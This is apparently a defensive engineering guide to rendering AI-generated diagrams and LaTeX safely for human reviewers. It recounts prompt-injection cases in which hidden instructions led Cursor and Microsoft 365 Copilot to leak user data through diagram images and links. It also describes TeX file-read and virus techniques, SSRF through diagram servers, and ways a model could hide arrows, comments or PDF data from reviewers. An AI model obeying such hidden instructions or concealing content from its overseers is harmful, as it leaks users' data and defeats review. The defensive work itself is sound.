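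### Four products that drew hostile diagrams

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on real AI products. The cases below come from their reports and from advisories. None of these sources describes an attack by criminals.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, could leak data without the user clicking anything. In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, a security researcher describes hiding instructions in a comment in a small C program and asking Cursor to explain the file. The assistant followed the instructions and drew a diagram containing a picture whose address included its stored notes about the user. When the diagram appeared, the browser component sent those notes to the researcher's server. In a second demonstration, the assistant searched the project for an API key, which is a password for programs, and sent that instead.

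The researcher points out that the diagram simply appears, so the user doesn't see the long address containing the data. A malicious model could also do this without outside instructions, and a review screen has to plan for that case. Cursor received the report of the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-54132, on 30 June 2025, fixed it on 7 July and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that one agent's Mermaid renderer would load an image shape from an address containing sensitive data without asking the user.

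The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot needed one click. Adam Logue found the flaw, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025). Rewterz's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Prompt Injection Flaw Enables Data Theft* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. A user asks Copilot to summarise an Excel file. The file contains instructions in white text, spread over several sheets.
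2. Copilot follows them and fetches the user's recent emails.
3. It converts the emails to hexadecimal code and splits the result into lines to get around length limits.
4. It draws a Mermaid diagram that looks like a login button, with a lock symbol. The button's link contains the encoded emails.
5. The user clicks the button, and the browser sends the emails to the attacker's server.

Hexadecimal code needs two characters for each byte, so a link with 2,000 characters of it carries 1,000 bytes, against 1,500 in base64url.

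Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 8 September and had patched it by 26 September. According to a summary of Logue's post on daily.dev, the patch removed the ability to interact with dynamic content in Mermaid diagrams, and Logue received no reward because the product was outside Microsoft's bounty scheme at the time.

The patch blocked one way to extract data from Copilot, but it did not stop hidden text from steering Copilot. Varonis later extracted an email title through an image in an ordinary Copilot answer.

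Lobe Chat, the chat application with the unsafe SVG renderer, had a similar flaw in its Mermaid renderer, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. According to OSV's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* (2026), the application passed text from users or the model to its Mermaid component without cleaning it. HTML in a label went straight into the page and could run a script there. The script could use one of the application's functions to start programs on the user's computer, and the advisory's demonstration opened the calculator.

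The advisory lists every version up to 1.143.2 as affected and lists no fixed version. Lobe Chat had fixed its SVG renderer in version 1.129.4, so versions from then through 1.143.2 still rendered Mermaid diagrams unsafely, even though Mermaid also produces SVG. The advisory doesn't state which security level the component used, but at `strict`, the tags in the label should have appeared as text.

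Intruder's *CVE-2026-23630* (2026) describes another case in Docmost, a program for shared company documentation, which inserted Mermaid's output into the page with React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Until version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw, a hostile diagram could run a script for everyone who viewed the page. According to the record, this was partly because the settings block could switch on HTML labels and override `securityLevel`. But `securityLevel` is on Mermaid's default locked list, so a diagram should not be able to override it, and the record does not explain the discrepancy. This is a good reason to test the locked list in the finished viewer, using a diagram that requests the `loose` level and contains a label that would look different if the request succeeded.

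| Product | Feature used | Click needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Picture | No | Version 1.3, July 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Yes | Links disabled, September 2025 |
| Lobe Chat | HTML in a label | No | OSV lists no fixed version |
| Docmost | HTML in a label | No | Version 0.24.0 |

The first two attacks needed no script. A builder who asks only whether Mermaid prevents cross-site scripting would have missed them both.

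### Diagrams that hide part of their source

A diagram can mislead a reviewer even if it is safe to draw. Suppose a model proposes a release process in a diagram that shows the boxes "Build", "Security review" and "Release", joined by arrows in that order. The source also contains a third arrow, straight from "Build" to "Release", styled to be transparent. The reviewer approves the process without seeing that arrow, and another program that follows the source could then skip the security review.

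Mermaid also allows comments, which never appear in the picture. They may contain ordinary notes or instructions for the next model that reads the file.

The viewer should therefore show the source beside the picture. Most diagrams are short enough for the reviewer to read the source quickly. For longer ones, the viewer can count the boxes and arrows in the source and list every comment and style rule separately, so the reviewer knows where to look.

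### Recommended settings

The safest way to draw each diagram is in its own sandboxed frame, served from a separate host under the strict renderer policy given earlier. The frame needs only `allow-scripts`. The policy blocks external images, including any that Mermaid adds to the page before DOMPurify runs.

Mermaid's own settings provide a further layer inside the frame:

```js
mermaid.initialize({
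  securityLevel: "strict",
  startOnLoad: false,
  suppressErrorRendering: true,
  htmlLabels: false,
  flowchart: { htmlLabels: false },
  maxTextSize: 20000,
  maxEdges: 300,
  secure: [
    "secure", "securityLevel", "startOnLoad",
    "maxTextSize", "suppressErrorRendering", "maxEdges",
    "fontFamily", "altFontFamily", "themeCSS", "themeVariables",
    "htmlLabels", "flowchart"
  ]
});
```

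- **`securityLevel`** stays at `strict`. Mermaid's sandbox level would add little, because the whole library is already in a frame, and it skips the final DOMPurify pass.
- **`startOnLoad`** is off so that Mermaid draws only what the viewer gives it. Otherwise it might also draw an element elsewhere on the page that happens to have the class name it looks for.
- **`suppressErrorRendering`** makes Mermaid report an error to the viewer instead of drawing an error picture. The viewer can then show its own message outside the frame, where a diagram can't imitate it.
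- **`htmlLabels`** is off in both places where the 11.0.0 code looks for it. Labels then become SVG text, which loses some formatting but keeps HTML out of the drawing.
- **`maxTextSize`** and **`maxEdges`** can be lower than these example values if reviewers only see small diagrams. The viewer should also check the length of the complete text before passing it on, since Mermaid measures it only after removing the settings block.
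- **`secure`** repeats the six default entries and adds the four that OSV's advisory recommends locking, along with the two that control HTML labels.

The longer list is still a block-list. A stricter viewer shows the source of any diagram that contains settings instead of drawing it. The model can usually send the diagram again without the settings, and the reviewer loses only the colours and fonts.

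The builder can also limit the types of diagram. Flowcharts and sequence diagrams, which show messages between people or programs, cover much of what models draw. A viewer that accepted only those two would have avoided both August flaws, because it would never have passed an architecture or radar diagram to the parser. The viewer has to check the type itself before passing the text to Mermaid, because Mermaid runs the parser to report a diagram's type.

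Mermaid should be version 11.16.1 or later, which includes the fixes for all five flaws from 2026. A team still using version 10 needs at least 10.9.6. The August flaws do not affect version 10 because they first appeared in 11.5.0 and 11.6.0. Somebody needs to be responsible for watching for new advisories, since the last two sets came three months apart.

Links are still a risk, because neither the frame nor its policy reliably stops a click from opening one. The drawing page can solve this by showing Mermaid's finished SVG in an `img` element, as a `data:` URL, instead of inserting it as markup. The browser then ignores links, scripts and outside addresses in the drawing. The page should also discard the function Mermaid returns for attaching click behaviour.

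An SVG in an `img` element must follow XML's stricter syntax, so some diagrams may fail to appear, and the viewer should then show the source instead. The SVG also can't use fonts loaded by the page, so the builder should choose one that is installed on the reviewers' computers. Otherwise the browser may substitute a wider font, and the labels will no longer fit the boxes Mermaid measured for them.

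## Graphviz, PlantUML, Vega and diagram servers

Mermaid normally draws in the reviewer's browser. Web applications usually run Graphviz and PlantUML, two older diagram programs, on a server. Vega, a language for charts, can run in either place. The risk with each depends on where the drawing code runs and what the source can make it read or fetch there.

### What changes when a server does the drawing

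When the browser draws a diagram, the drawing code can reach the reviewer's session unless a sandboxed frame prevents it. A server can instead draw the diagram and send the browser only the result. No diagram code then runs in the browser, according to *More than flowcharts* (2026), a report on diagram software by the security company Snyk.

A diagram server runs the model's source on the server instead of in the browser, on a machine that holds configuration files and passwords and is often inside the company's network. The same-origin policy doesn't apply to a program on a server, so the program can read the reply to any request it sends.

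This makes server-side request forgery (SSRF) possible, an attack in which someone gets a server to send a request to an address they choose. The request can reach addresses that the server can access but the attacker can't reach directly. For example, an internal wiki may block all outside connections but accept requests from the company's own servers without a password. Cloud machines also have a metadata address, where each machine can look up its configuration and sometimes temporary credentials for other services.

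The settings around a diagram can cause SSRF too. According to a 2025 bug report on the wiki software XWiki, a page's author could choose the server that drew its PlantUML diagrams, and the wiki's server would then contact that address. On a review screen, the drawing server's address belongs in the builder's configuration, where documents can't change it.

Sometimes the drawing server belongs to another company. AppsFoundry's *Data Security & Privacy Statement for 'PlantUML for Confluence'* says that the add-on sends diagram code to PlantUML.com by default. AppsFoundry calls this data a "hash", but PlantUML.com can draw the diagram from it, so it must contain the text in recoverable form. Confidential text in a diagram would therefore leave the user's company even if the diagram code were not malicious.

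### Graphviz

Graphviz draws networks of boxes and arrows from a text language called DOT. The `image` attribute puts a picture inside a box. According to Graphviz's *image* documentation, the picture has to be a local file, so a DOT file can't use this attribute to send a network request. It can still make Graphviz open a picture on the machine that draws the diagram. The diagram can also list the folders to search for the picture, according to Graphviz's *imagepath* documentation.

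The file must be in a recognised picture format, typically JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, SVG or PostScript. This rules out a password file but not a screenshot or a scanned contract.

Graphviz has an environment variable for web servers, `SERVER_NAME`, but the *Command Line* documentation says only that the variable "restricts access to image files", which is too vague to rely on. The same page lists options that write output to a named file or copy a file into PostScript output, so the model should never supply any part of the command line.

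The developers don't present Graphviz as safe for hostile input. In *add a '--filepath=…' option to replace '$GV_FILE_PATH'*, Fernandez wrote that his new option for locating files was not a security mechanism, and that anyone processing untrusted input was assumed to run Graphviz inside some other containment. A reply in *MIME type for downloading .dot files*, a Graphviz forum thread, adds that Graphviz is written in C, where small mistakes can corrupt memory, and that it has "quite a few" unfixed bugs found by fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it fails. Debian's *CVE-2020-18032* describes an older memory flaw, since fixed, that let a crafted file run code.

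Graphviz now comes with *dot_sandbox*, a wrapper for untrusted diagrams. Its source code shows that it cuts off the network and makes the file system read-only. If it finds no sandboxing tool on the machine, it does not draw the diagram. The whole file system remains readable, so a diagram can still open any picture that the user running Graphviz can open. The wrapper works best inside a container that holds no other files.

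Graphviz can also put links in a drawing. It once let authors attach JavaScript to a click, but a user in *[Query] Onclick attribute not working in Graphviz 2.40.1* found that this had stopped working. One reply suggested that the security concerns "might be overblown" and that the developers could restore the feature. Because the feature could return, a builder should have Graphviz output a PNG.

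### PlantUML

PlantUML is a Java program for drawing software designs. A line beginning with `!include` inserts text from another file, which can be on the machine's disk or at a web address. A security profile, chosen by whoever runs PlantUML, decides what such lines can reach. The documentation from PlantUML describes five:

| Profile | Local files | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| `UNSECURE` | All | All |
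| `LEGACY` (default) | All | All |
| `INTERNET` | Only those on an allow-list | All on ports 80 and 443, others by allow-list |
| `ALLOWLIST` | Only those on an allow-list | Only those on an allow-list |
| `SANDBOX` | None | None |

PlantUML's default security profile gives a hostile diagram full access. The `INTERNET` profile, which PlantUML's developers designed for web servers, still permits SSRF because it allows connections to the standard web ports, 80 and 443, which internal websites also use. The documentation mentions that an administrator might add the port of "some Intranet server" to the allow-list.

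A review server should run PlantUML with the `SANDBOX` security profile. PlantUML's *Enum Class SecurityProfile* describes this profile as meant for testing because it is "not very useful for users". Ordinary users want their includes to work, but a reviewer only needs a picture of the text the model delivered. Under `SANDBOX`, PlantUML can still read one local file, the Graphviz program it uses for layout.

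An allow-list is harder to get right. According to PlantUML's *Recent changes*, `!include` has followed redirects from one address to another since March 2025. If an approved site redirects to an internal address, the allow-list will block the request only if PlantUML checks the second address too, and a builder would have to test whether it does. PlantUML can also log in to websites with stored passwords or tokens, so a drawing server for untrusted output should have none of these.

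Drawing a diagram on a server keeps the diagram code out of the browser, but the finished picture can still contain a script from the diagram's author. PlantUML accepts Graphviz's DOT language, and before version 1.2026.0 its filter for DOT diagrams missed scripts written in encoded characters. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0858* (2026) reports that the resulting SVG could run a script in the application displaying it.

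The developers fixed the flaw in January 2026 by removing SVG output for DOT diagrams. In May they restored it for the `UNSECURE` profile, and twelve days later they added a profile called `INTERNET_WITH_DOTSVG`. An administrator who switches profiles to restore a missing feature could therefore undo the protection, a risk that PNG output avoids.

PlantUML now also has a JavaScript version that runs in the browser without a server, so it needs the same kind of frame and policy as Mermaid. Its June 2026 release enabled a function for loading JSON data, which is another reason for the policy to block outside connections.

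### Vega and Vega-Lite

A Vega chart is a JSON file that lists data, shapes and short formulas, called expressions, for things such as the height of a bar. Vega-Lite is a shorter notation that expands into Vega.

Vega expressions are written in a restricted form of JavaScript. According to Vega's *Expression Interpreter* documentation, Vega checks each expression and by default turns it into a JavaScript function while the page is running. A strict content security policy forbids creating code from text. A builder could allow it by adding `'unsafe-eval'` to the policy, but any other script that got into the frame could then create code from text too.

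The alternative is Vega's interpreter, which treats an expression as a tree of operations, such as "divide this value by that one", and carries out each operation without generating JavaScript. The builder loads the interpreter, tells Vega's parser to keep the trees, and passes the interpreter to the chart. In Vega's tests, the first drawing took about 10% longer on average, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice.

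The interpreter has stopped some attacks but not others. OSV's *CVE-2025-26619* describes a flaw that let expressions call JavaScript functions they were never meant to reach, and the interpreter protected against it. (The record also recommends running Vega "without" the interpreter, which is evidently a slip for "with".)

Attackers could exploit two later flaws even when Vega used the interpreter. According to CVELogic's *Vega Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) via expressions abusing toString calls*, one worked only on pages that made Vega and a chart object available to all of their scripts, as Vega's own online editor does. The other misused an internal function. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66648* (2026) lists no workaround for it except upgrading to version 6.1.1 of the `vega-functions` component. A builder should use the interpreter but still put Vega in a sandboxed frame that contains few other objects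 an expression could misuse.

A chart can also load its data from a URL. In the browser, the frame's policy blocks the request, but on a server, Vega can read data from the disk or the network. The viewer should therefore accept only charts that contain their data, so that the reviewer can compare the chart with its data. The reviewer can't reliably do this if the data is on a server whose owner can change it after approval.

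### Kroki's safe modes

Kroki is a server that draws many diagram languages through one interface, including all the ones above. It draws some by running separate programs on the server, and draws Mermaid in a headless browser. A company can install its own copy or use Kroki's free public service, which would again send the model's text to a third party.

Kroki's *Configuration* documentation describes three modes:

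- `UNSAFE` switches the protections off.
- `SAFE` relies on each diagram program's own protections and puts PlantUML in its `ALLOWLIST` profile.
- `SECURE`, the default, is meant to prevent all attempts to read files or fetch addresses. It puts PlantUML in `SANDBOX`.

Snyk's researchers used Vega to bypass Kroki's default mode. Before drawing a chart, Kroki checked it for outside data sources, but only in one of the two forms in which a chart can list its data. Anyone who could get Kroki to draw a chart in the other form could make the server read a local file and print its contents in the picture, without an outbound request. The researchers demonstrated the attack through GitLab, which can send diagrams in a project's documents to Kroki. Kroki's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-14896, in version 0.29.1.

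Kroki's check and Vega interpreted the same chart differently, much as a sanitiser and a browser can parse the same markup differently. Extending the check was a reasonable repair, but removing Vega's access to files and the network is a better one. According to Kroki's current documentation, the Vega program it now uses has no such access in any mode, so a chart that gets past the check can't read from either.

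Some risks remain under `SECURE`:

- Kroki's developers don't review the code of the diagram programs, and say so.
- The browser that draws Mermaid may still load local files, although it can't load anything from other hosts. Its container should hold nothing confidential.
- The security policy that Kroki sends with its pictures blocks scripts but not outside images, so an SVG opened in its own tab might still send a request. The documentation gives a stricter policy that an administrator can set, and a PNG avoids the problem.
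- Kroki accepts connections from every network by default. A builder should restrict it to the review system.

Kroki also limits drawing time to 5 seconds for most diagram programs, 20 for Java libraries such as PlantUML, and 10 for Mermaid. These limits help with a diagram that never finishes, but a program can use up the memory well before the time limit. *Security Considerations for Public Hosted Instances*, written for kroki-rs, a separate Rust version of Kroki, recommends limits on memory, processor use and the number of processes, along with a firewall that blocks unnecessary outbound connections.

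### One diagram drawn in three places

Suppose a model has read a confidential customer list and then writes a PlantUML diagram of an ordering system. The diagram includes a "colour scheme" from an outside address that encodes part of the customer list. The diagram also includes a page from the company's internal wiki.

If PlantUML runs in the reviewer's browser and follows both includes, and the builder has set no content security policy, the outside server receives the customer data, the reviewer's network address and the time of the review. The browser may also contact the wiki, but the same-origin policy normally prevents the diagram from reading the reply. With the strict content security policy, the browser blocks both includes, so the customer data isn't sent to the outside server.

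**On an ordinary company server**, PlantUML runs with its default profile. The outside server receives the same customer data, but from the company server. The wiki also returns its page, because it accepts requests from machines on the internal network, and PlantUML inserts the page into the diagram. The model's author can read that page if the picture goes back to the model, which happens whenever an agent checks its drawing. PlantUML also has functions for processing text, so a builder should assume a diagram could put the wiki's text into the address of another include. The `INTERNET` profile would change nothing here if the wiki uses a standard web port.

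**On a disposable machine** that has no network and holds only the diagram and the drawing program, both includes fail, and the author doesn't learn that somebody opened the file. The reviewer gets an error message and the source, where the long address is easy to see. The machine should return only a PNG. If it returned an SVG containing an outside address and the viewer placed that SVG inline, the reviewer's browser would send the request that the machine had prevented.

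The company server leaks the most data, although a team is likely to have one already. Moving rendering off the reviewer's computer helps only if the new machine holds, or can reach, less sensitive data.

| Language or service | Where it runs | File reads | Network fetches | Strictest documented setting | What remains open under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphviz | Usually a server | Local pictures | None through the image attribute | `dot_sandbox` | Reading local pictures, memory errors, links in SVG output |
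| PlantUML | Usually a server, with a newer browser version | All files by default | All addresses by default | `SANDBOX` profile | Flaws in PlantUML or Graphviz, links in SVG output, very large diagrams |
| Vega and Vega-Lite | Browser or server | Data files, on a server only | Data and pictures | Interpreter with a strict content security policy | Flaws that work despite the interpreter, very large charts |
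| Kroki | Server | Depends on the language and mode | Depends on the language and mode | `SECURE` mode | Gaps in its checks, local files in the Mermaid browser, outside images in SVG output |

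## LaTeX documents: compiling is running a program

To see the pages a LaTeX file describes, somebody has to compile it with TeX, the typesetting program that underlies LaTeX. TeX carries out the file's commands on the machine where it runs. The current version of TeX Live, a widely used collection of TeX software, has no setting that stops a document from reading files. PlantUML poses a similar problem, but its strictest profile stops a diagram from accessing files or URLs.

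### Why TeX is a programming language

LaTeX authors can define their own commands, called macros:

```latex
\newcommand{\dose}[1]{#1 mg per day}
Patients received \dose{5}.
```

TeX replaces the macro with its definition and prints "Patients received 5 mg per day." Macros can also call other macros, test conditions and repeat themselves. In *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?*, Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla describe TeX's macro language as Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation a computer can carry out. No checker can therefore tell for every document whether compilation will finish.

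Limiting the length of the source doesn't solve this. About 31 short lines can define one macro as a single word and each of 30 more macros as two copies of the one before. The last macro then expands to 2^30 words, more than a billion.

TeX also reads and writes files. A book may have its chapters in separate files that TeX reads in. TeX knows the page numbers for the table of contents only after it has laid out the pages, so it saves them in a helper file and reads them on the next run. A hostile document can use the same commands to read or write other files.

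A document can bypass a filter that searches its source for forbidden commands, because TeX lets the document change how it is read. TeX assigns each character to one of sixteen categories, and the backslash's category marks the start of a command. A document can move another character into that category, and a filter that looks for a backslash followed by a forbidden word will miss commands that start with the new character. Checkoway and colleagues also got past filters by assembling a command's name from pieces, and by using internal commands that few people other than package writers know. An allow-list of commands has the same weakness, because the filter still has to work out where each command begins.

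MathTran, one of the services they tested, instead used a rewritten version of plain TeX with only typesetting commands, and none of their attempts to read files worked there.

### Shell escape and its three settings

Shell escape lets a document run operating-system commands during compilation. TeX writes to files through numbered streams, and streams above 15 can't belong to a file. According to the LaTeX Project's *The shellesc Package* (2023), many TeX programs therefore use stream 18 to pass commands to the system, which is why people often call the feature "write18".

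| Setting | How to get it | What a document can run |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The option `-no-shell-escape` | No outside programs |
| Restricted | TeX Live's default for LaTeX | Programs on a short list |
| Full | The option `-shell-escape` | Any command that the user running TeX could run |

Restricted mode exists because some documents need a helper program, for example to sort an index or convert a picture. Berry (2025), in *texlive[73918] trunk* gives TeX Live's criteria for the list of allowed programs. A program must have a practical use, be unable to start arbitrary other programs, limit where it writes, and have no known exploitable bugs. Berry, who maintains TeX Live, adds that the last point holds only to the best of the developers' knowledge.

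LuaTeX is a version of TeX that also runs Lua, a general programming language, inside the document. Lua has its own functions for files and commands, so the developers have to enforce every limit in both languages. In 2016 a member of the TeX Live mailing list reported that LuaTeX now applied the shell-escape setting to Lua's command functions too. Berry (2016), in *running tex and lua under restricted shell escape*, welcomed this but doubted that it meant much if a document could load outside program libraries. He also asked whether the limits on writing files applied to Lua. Carlisle (2016), in the same discussion, agreed that `texlua`, which runs Lua programs without typesetting anything, has unrestricted access and doesn't belong on the permitted list.

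Later flaws justified that caution. Before version 1.17.0, released in 2023, LuaTeX let documents run shell commands regardless of the setting (CVE-2023-32700). Ubuntu's *USN-7985-1* (2026) announces a fix for another TeX Live flaw, which let documents send arbitrary network requests. A hostile paper could therefore have sent out what it read even if nobody shared the PDF. A review server should use pdfTeX, which has no Lua, for every document that doesn't depend on LuaTeX.

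### What a document can do with shell escape off

Turning shell escape off prevents a document from starting other programs, but TeX itself still reads and writes files. The manual for *Kpathsea library*, the part of TeX Live that finds files, gives the general aim of its security measures as making an untrusted document "safe to execute", in the sense that the document can't change the system. That aim does not include keeping the system's files secret, and the defaults in TeX Live 2026 reflect this:

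| Action | Default | Can TeX's own settings tighten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | The restricted list | Yes, by turning shell escape off |
| Writing files | The working folder, the folders below it, and an output folder if the administrator names one | No, this is already the strictest setting |
| Reading files | Any file that the user running TeX can read | No |
| Running time | No limit | No |

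Before TeX Live 2026, the strict value of a setting called `openin_any` kept documents from reading files outside permitted folders. According to the release notes in preining.info's *TeX Live 2026 released* (2026), the setting no longer has any effect because, as far as anyone knew, the permissive value was the only one that people used or found useful.

Checkoway and colleagues recommended the strict value, and one of the two previewers that resisted their file-reading attacks used it together with an isolated environment. Adrian (2020), in *Why is `openin_any = p` restricting access to packages in TEXMFDIST?*, asked how to stop documents from reading arbitrary files while still letting them load standard packages. The strict value had caused trouble with packages before, which was a practical reason to drop it. But an administrator who upgrades an old server may still have the line in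 the configuration file and believe it works.

The danger of LaTeX documents reading private files is much older than this change. Küster (2005), in *Bug#316154*, passed on a user's request to make Debian's default stricter. The user pointed out that a LaTeX document could read a person's private login key, and that it was easy to get somebody to compile a file and send back the result before looking at it.

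Writing files is harder to abuse, since TeX Live's default setting, "paranoid", confines it to a few folders. According to *texlive[68508] Build/source/texk*, the setting rejects paths that lead up to a parent folder. A document may still be able to overwrite an important file in the working folder, such as a build script that another program will run later. Checkoway and colleagues also warn that if a server compiles in a folder visible on the web, a document could leave a program there for the web server to run. A developer in *Status of restricted \write18 and epstopdf conversion* concluded that the strict setting protects people only if they never compile untrusted files in their home folder.

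### From a virus to the online editors

In 2010, Checkoway and colleagues showed that a LaTeX document could spread a virus using file access alone. Their virus targeted MiKTeX, the most common TeX distribution on Windows, which at that time put no limits on where a document could write. When somebody compiled an infected paper on Windows XP, TeX wrote a script into the folder of programs that start at login. At the next login, the script copied the virus into the user's other LaTeX documents. The TeX part took 21 lines and used no shell escape. The virus did nothing except spread, but the script could have downloaded and run any program.

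The researchers then examined thirteen websites that compiled LaTeX for visitors. Six handled single formulas, six handled whole documents, and the thirteenth was MathTran. The researchers could read files through most of these sites, but read only files with no security value. The formula sites placed each visitor's text inside a mathematical environment, but a visitor could close that environment and continue outside it. Several sites filtered commands, with little success. After the researchers reported the flaws, some operators changed their rules and others closed their services.

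Such code can also be outside the main document. A paper usually comes with a bibliography database and sometimes with style files, and both can contain TeX commands. Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla point out in *Don't take LaTeX files from strangers* (2010) that even careful people copy bibliography entries from websites. A reviewer who reads only the paper's main file may miss a command that TeX runs when it reaches the references.

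### The argument over restricted mode

TeX Live's developers had been arguing about restricted mode since the year before. In *Security issues for restricted shell escape*, Oberdiek (2009) quoted draft settings from a test version, which permitted at least 25 programs, including TeX itself and the plotting program gnuplot. Berry defended the mode because it at least stopped a document from directly running a command to delete everything. Oberdiek replied that a document could trivially do the same thing through several of the permitted programs.

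The developers also had to decide who was responsible for guarding against unsafe files. Most users treat a stranger's TeX file as a document and would never think of inspecting it first. If they should treat it like a stranger's shell script, then the responsibility is theirs, and restricted mode is mostly a convenience. Philip Taylor, quoted in Pégourié-Gonnard (2009), wanted the version of TeX with shell access to have a different name, so that nobody could run a malicious document without a conscious decision. Pégourié-Gonnard replied that this was already roughly the case, since full access needed an extra option.

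Knuth's position was closer to the shell-script view. In a passage that Checkoway and colleagues quote, he wrote that he never intended TeX to withstand malicious attacks, and that computers have general mechanisms to keep faulty software from doing serious damage.

Both sides had a point, because TeX files are programs that people treat as documents. The builder of a review screen should set up the compiler as something that runs programs, and expect reviewers to treat the files as documents.

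Oberdiek's concern proved justified in 2016. The permitted list still included MetaPost, a program for drawing figures, which can call another program to typeset labels. A document could choose that other program and so run any command, even in restricted mode (CVE-2016-10243). TeX Live then took MetaPost off the list. The settings Enrico posted in April 2017 (*texosquery and shell escape*) permit eight programs, not including MetaPost.

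The TeX programs had also been removed from the list. Berry explained in 2016 that a TeX program started from inside a document could turn on full shell escape for itself, unless the developers built special versions that prevented this. The list still changes. TeX Live 2025 added a helper that colours program listings, and each added program must be safe with hostile input. A review server can avoid relying on the list by turning shell escape off completely.

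### Filters against containers

In *Can You Accept LaTeX Files from Strangers?*, Lacombe, Masalygina and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on the services that had since become popular. They wrote a LaTeX package that collected information about the machine and hid it in the finished PDF. Someone could spread such a package as a template, wait for people to publish papers made with it, and extract the data from the PDFs.

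The researchers hid the data in a compressed object that no page of the PDF refers to, so viewers never draw it. They had considered using white text underneath other elements, but a reader copying a paragraph could find that by accident.

They tested five online editors and two preprint servers:

| Defence | Services | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Shell escape off, but files readable | PLMlatex | The server's network address and its web-server settings |
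| Shell escape, file access and LuaTeX all blocked | Authorea and both preprint servers | Nothing |
| No restrictions on commands, but compilation in a container | Overleaf, Papeeria and CoCalc | Details of the container, mostly of little use |

PLMlatex is the clearest warning for a builder, because the researchers learned about the server without ever running a shell command there. They read one network file, looked up the address in it, found out which web server the machine used, and guessed from that where its configuration was.

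Lacombe and colleagues recommend that services always use a container. Their results alone don't prove that containers are safer than restrictions, since the three services that blocked everything leaked nothing. The better argument for containers is that a complete list of dangerous commands is hard to write, and blocking them all breaks many legitimate packages. A container doesn't need such a list and can limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, although its safety depends on the container software.

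Later advisories support their advice. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-7781* (2025) describes insufficient filtering in the part of the learning platform Moodle that turns TeX notation into pictures. On sites where pdfTeX was available, an attacker could read files from the server.

Indico, a program for managing conferences, had a similar flaw with worse consequences. It filtered LaTeX before compiling it on the server. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33046 Detail*, obscure LaTeX syntax and flaws in TeX Live let an attacker bypass the filter, then read local files or run code with the rights of the user running Indico. The record lists a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. Ecosyste.ms lists an earlier LaTeX flaw in Indico, fixed in version 2.2.3, that an attacker could also exploit only if the server could run LaTeX.

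The developers fixed the new flaw in version 3.3.12, but they no longer rely on the filter alone. Indico's *SECURITY UPDATE* makes a containerised renderer the only supported way of using LaTeX. It also notes that people who run Indico in Docker may have to give Indico's container "privileged" mode so that it can start the renderer's container. That mode gives a container extensive access to its host, which an attacker who broke into Indico by some other route could also use. For a review screen, it is better to put the compiler on a separate machine.

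### The PDF is a second active format

Even if the compiler is isolated, the finished PDF may be unsafe to send to the reviewer, because it can contain JavaScript, links, forms and attached files. A common LaTeX package adds links, and pdfTeX also lets a document write its own objects into the PDF, which is how Lacombe and colleagues hid their data. Whoever writes the source therefore controls much more of the PDF than its visible text.

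Checkoway and colleagues cite a report that about 80% of exploits in the last quarter of 2009 used malicious PDF files. Many people then opened PDFs in vulnerable versions of Adobe's software, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk today. Browsers' built-in PDF viewers give scripts fewer permissions, but links still work in them, and clicking a reference can send out data in the URL, as in a web page.

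The programs that read these files also have flaws. Ubuntu's notice describes memory errors in TeX Live's PDF-reading code that might have let an attacker run code on two older Ubuntu releases. Such an attack would not need shell escape. It could come from a damaged PDF that the paper includes as a figure, so the machine that compiles the paper is at risk as well as the reviewer's.

TeX can also produce a SyncTeX file, which lets an editor jump from a place in the PDF to the matching line of source. Debian's *CVE-2026-63729* describes a flaw in the SyncTeX parser, which TeX Live supplies and the PDF viewer Evince also uses. A malformed file could crash the program reading it and possibly run code. A review system doesn't need the SyncTeX file and should not pass it on.

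A PDF can also contain white text, which an automatic checker may read although the reviewer can't see it.

### Ways to display a paper

**Showing the source** is the safest choice. LaTeX shown as escaped text does not run, and a reviewer can see every address and definition. The viewer also has to show the style files and the bibliography database. Reviewers must not paste the source into their own LaTeX editor, which may compile it automatically. Prose with a few simple formulas is readable as source, but a page of aligned equations is hard to read.

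**Drawing only the mathematics** keeps most of the safety. The viewer shows everything as text except the formulas, which it passes to KaTeX or MathJax, JavaScript programs that draw them in the browser. These programs support much of LaTeX's mathematical notation but do not run TeX, so they have no TeX commands for reading or writing files.

Both programs can produce more than symbols, including links and HTML attributes, so their settings matter:

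- KaTeX's `trust` setting is off by default and should stay off. It controls the commands that create links, load pictures or add HTML attributes.
- KaTeX's `maxExpand` setting stops a formula after 1,000 macro expansions by default, which would end the doubling example long before it reached a billion words. The `maxSize` setting has no limit by default, so a formula can draw an enormous black rectangle unless the builder sets one.
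- MathJax has a Safe extension that filters addresses, styles and class names. The builder has to load it, because it is not active by default.

A builder should use KaTeX 0.16.21 or later. Version 0.16.10 fixed flaws that let a formula bypass the expansion limit, and 0.16.21 fixed one that could run a script when `trust` was on. The surrounding application can also introduce vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59035* (2025) describes cross-site scripting in Indico when it displayed LaTeX formulas in conference abstracts, but does not name the program that rendered them. Formulas therefore belong in a sandboxed frame with a strict content security policy, as Mermaid diagrams do.

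**Compiling the whole paper** is necessary when layout, figures or page count matter. It should happen on a disposable machine, as follows:

1. The system copies the paper, its style files and its bibliography into an empty folder. The machine holds TeX, fonts and nothing confidential, and has no network.
2. An ordinary user account runs pdfTeX with shell escape off. Lacombe and colleagues warn never to compile as the administrator, because the document would then have access to every file.
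3. The system stops the job if it exceeds fixed limits, for example 60 seconds, 1 gigabyte of memory and 100 megabytes of output.
4. The same machine converts the PDF into pictures and returns only those, along with TeX's log.
5. The viewer shows the log as escaped text and labels it as untrusted, since a document can write its own lines there, including a false report that everything went well.

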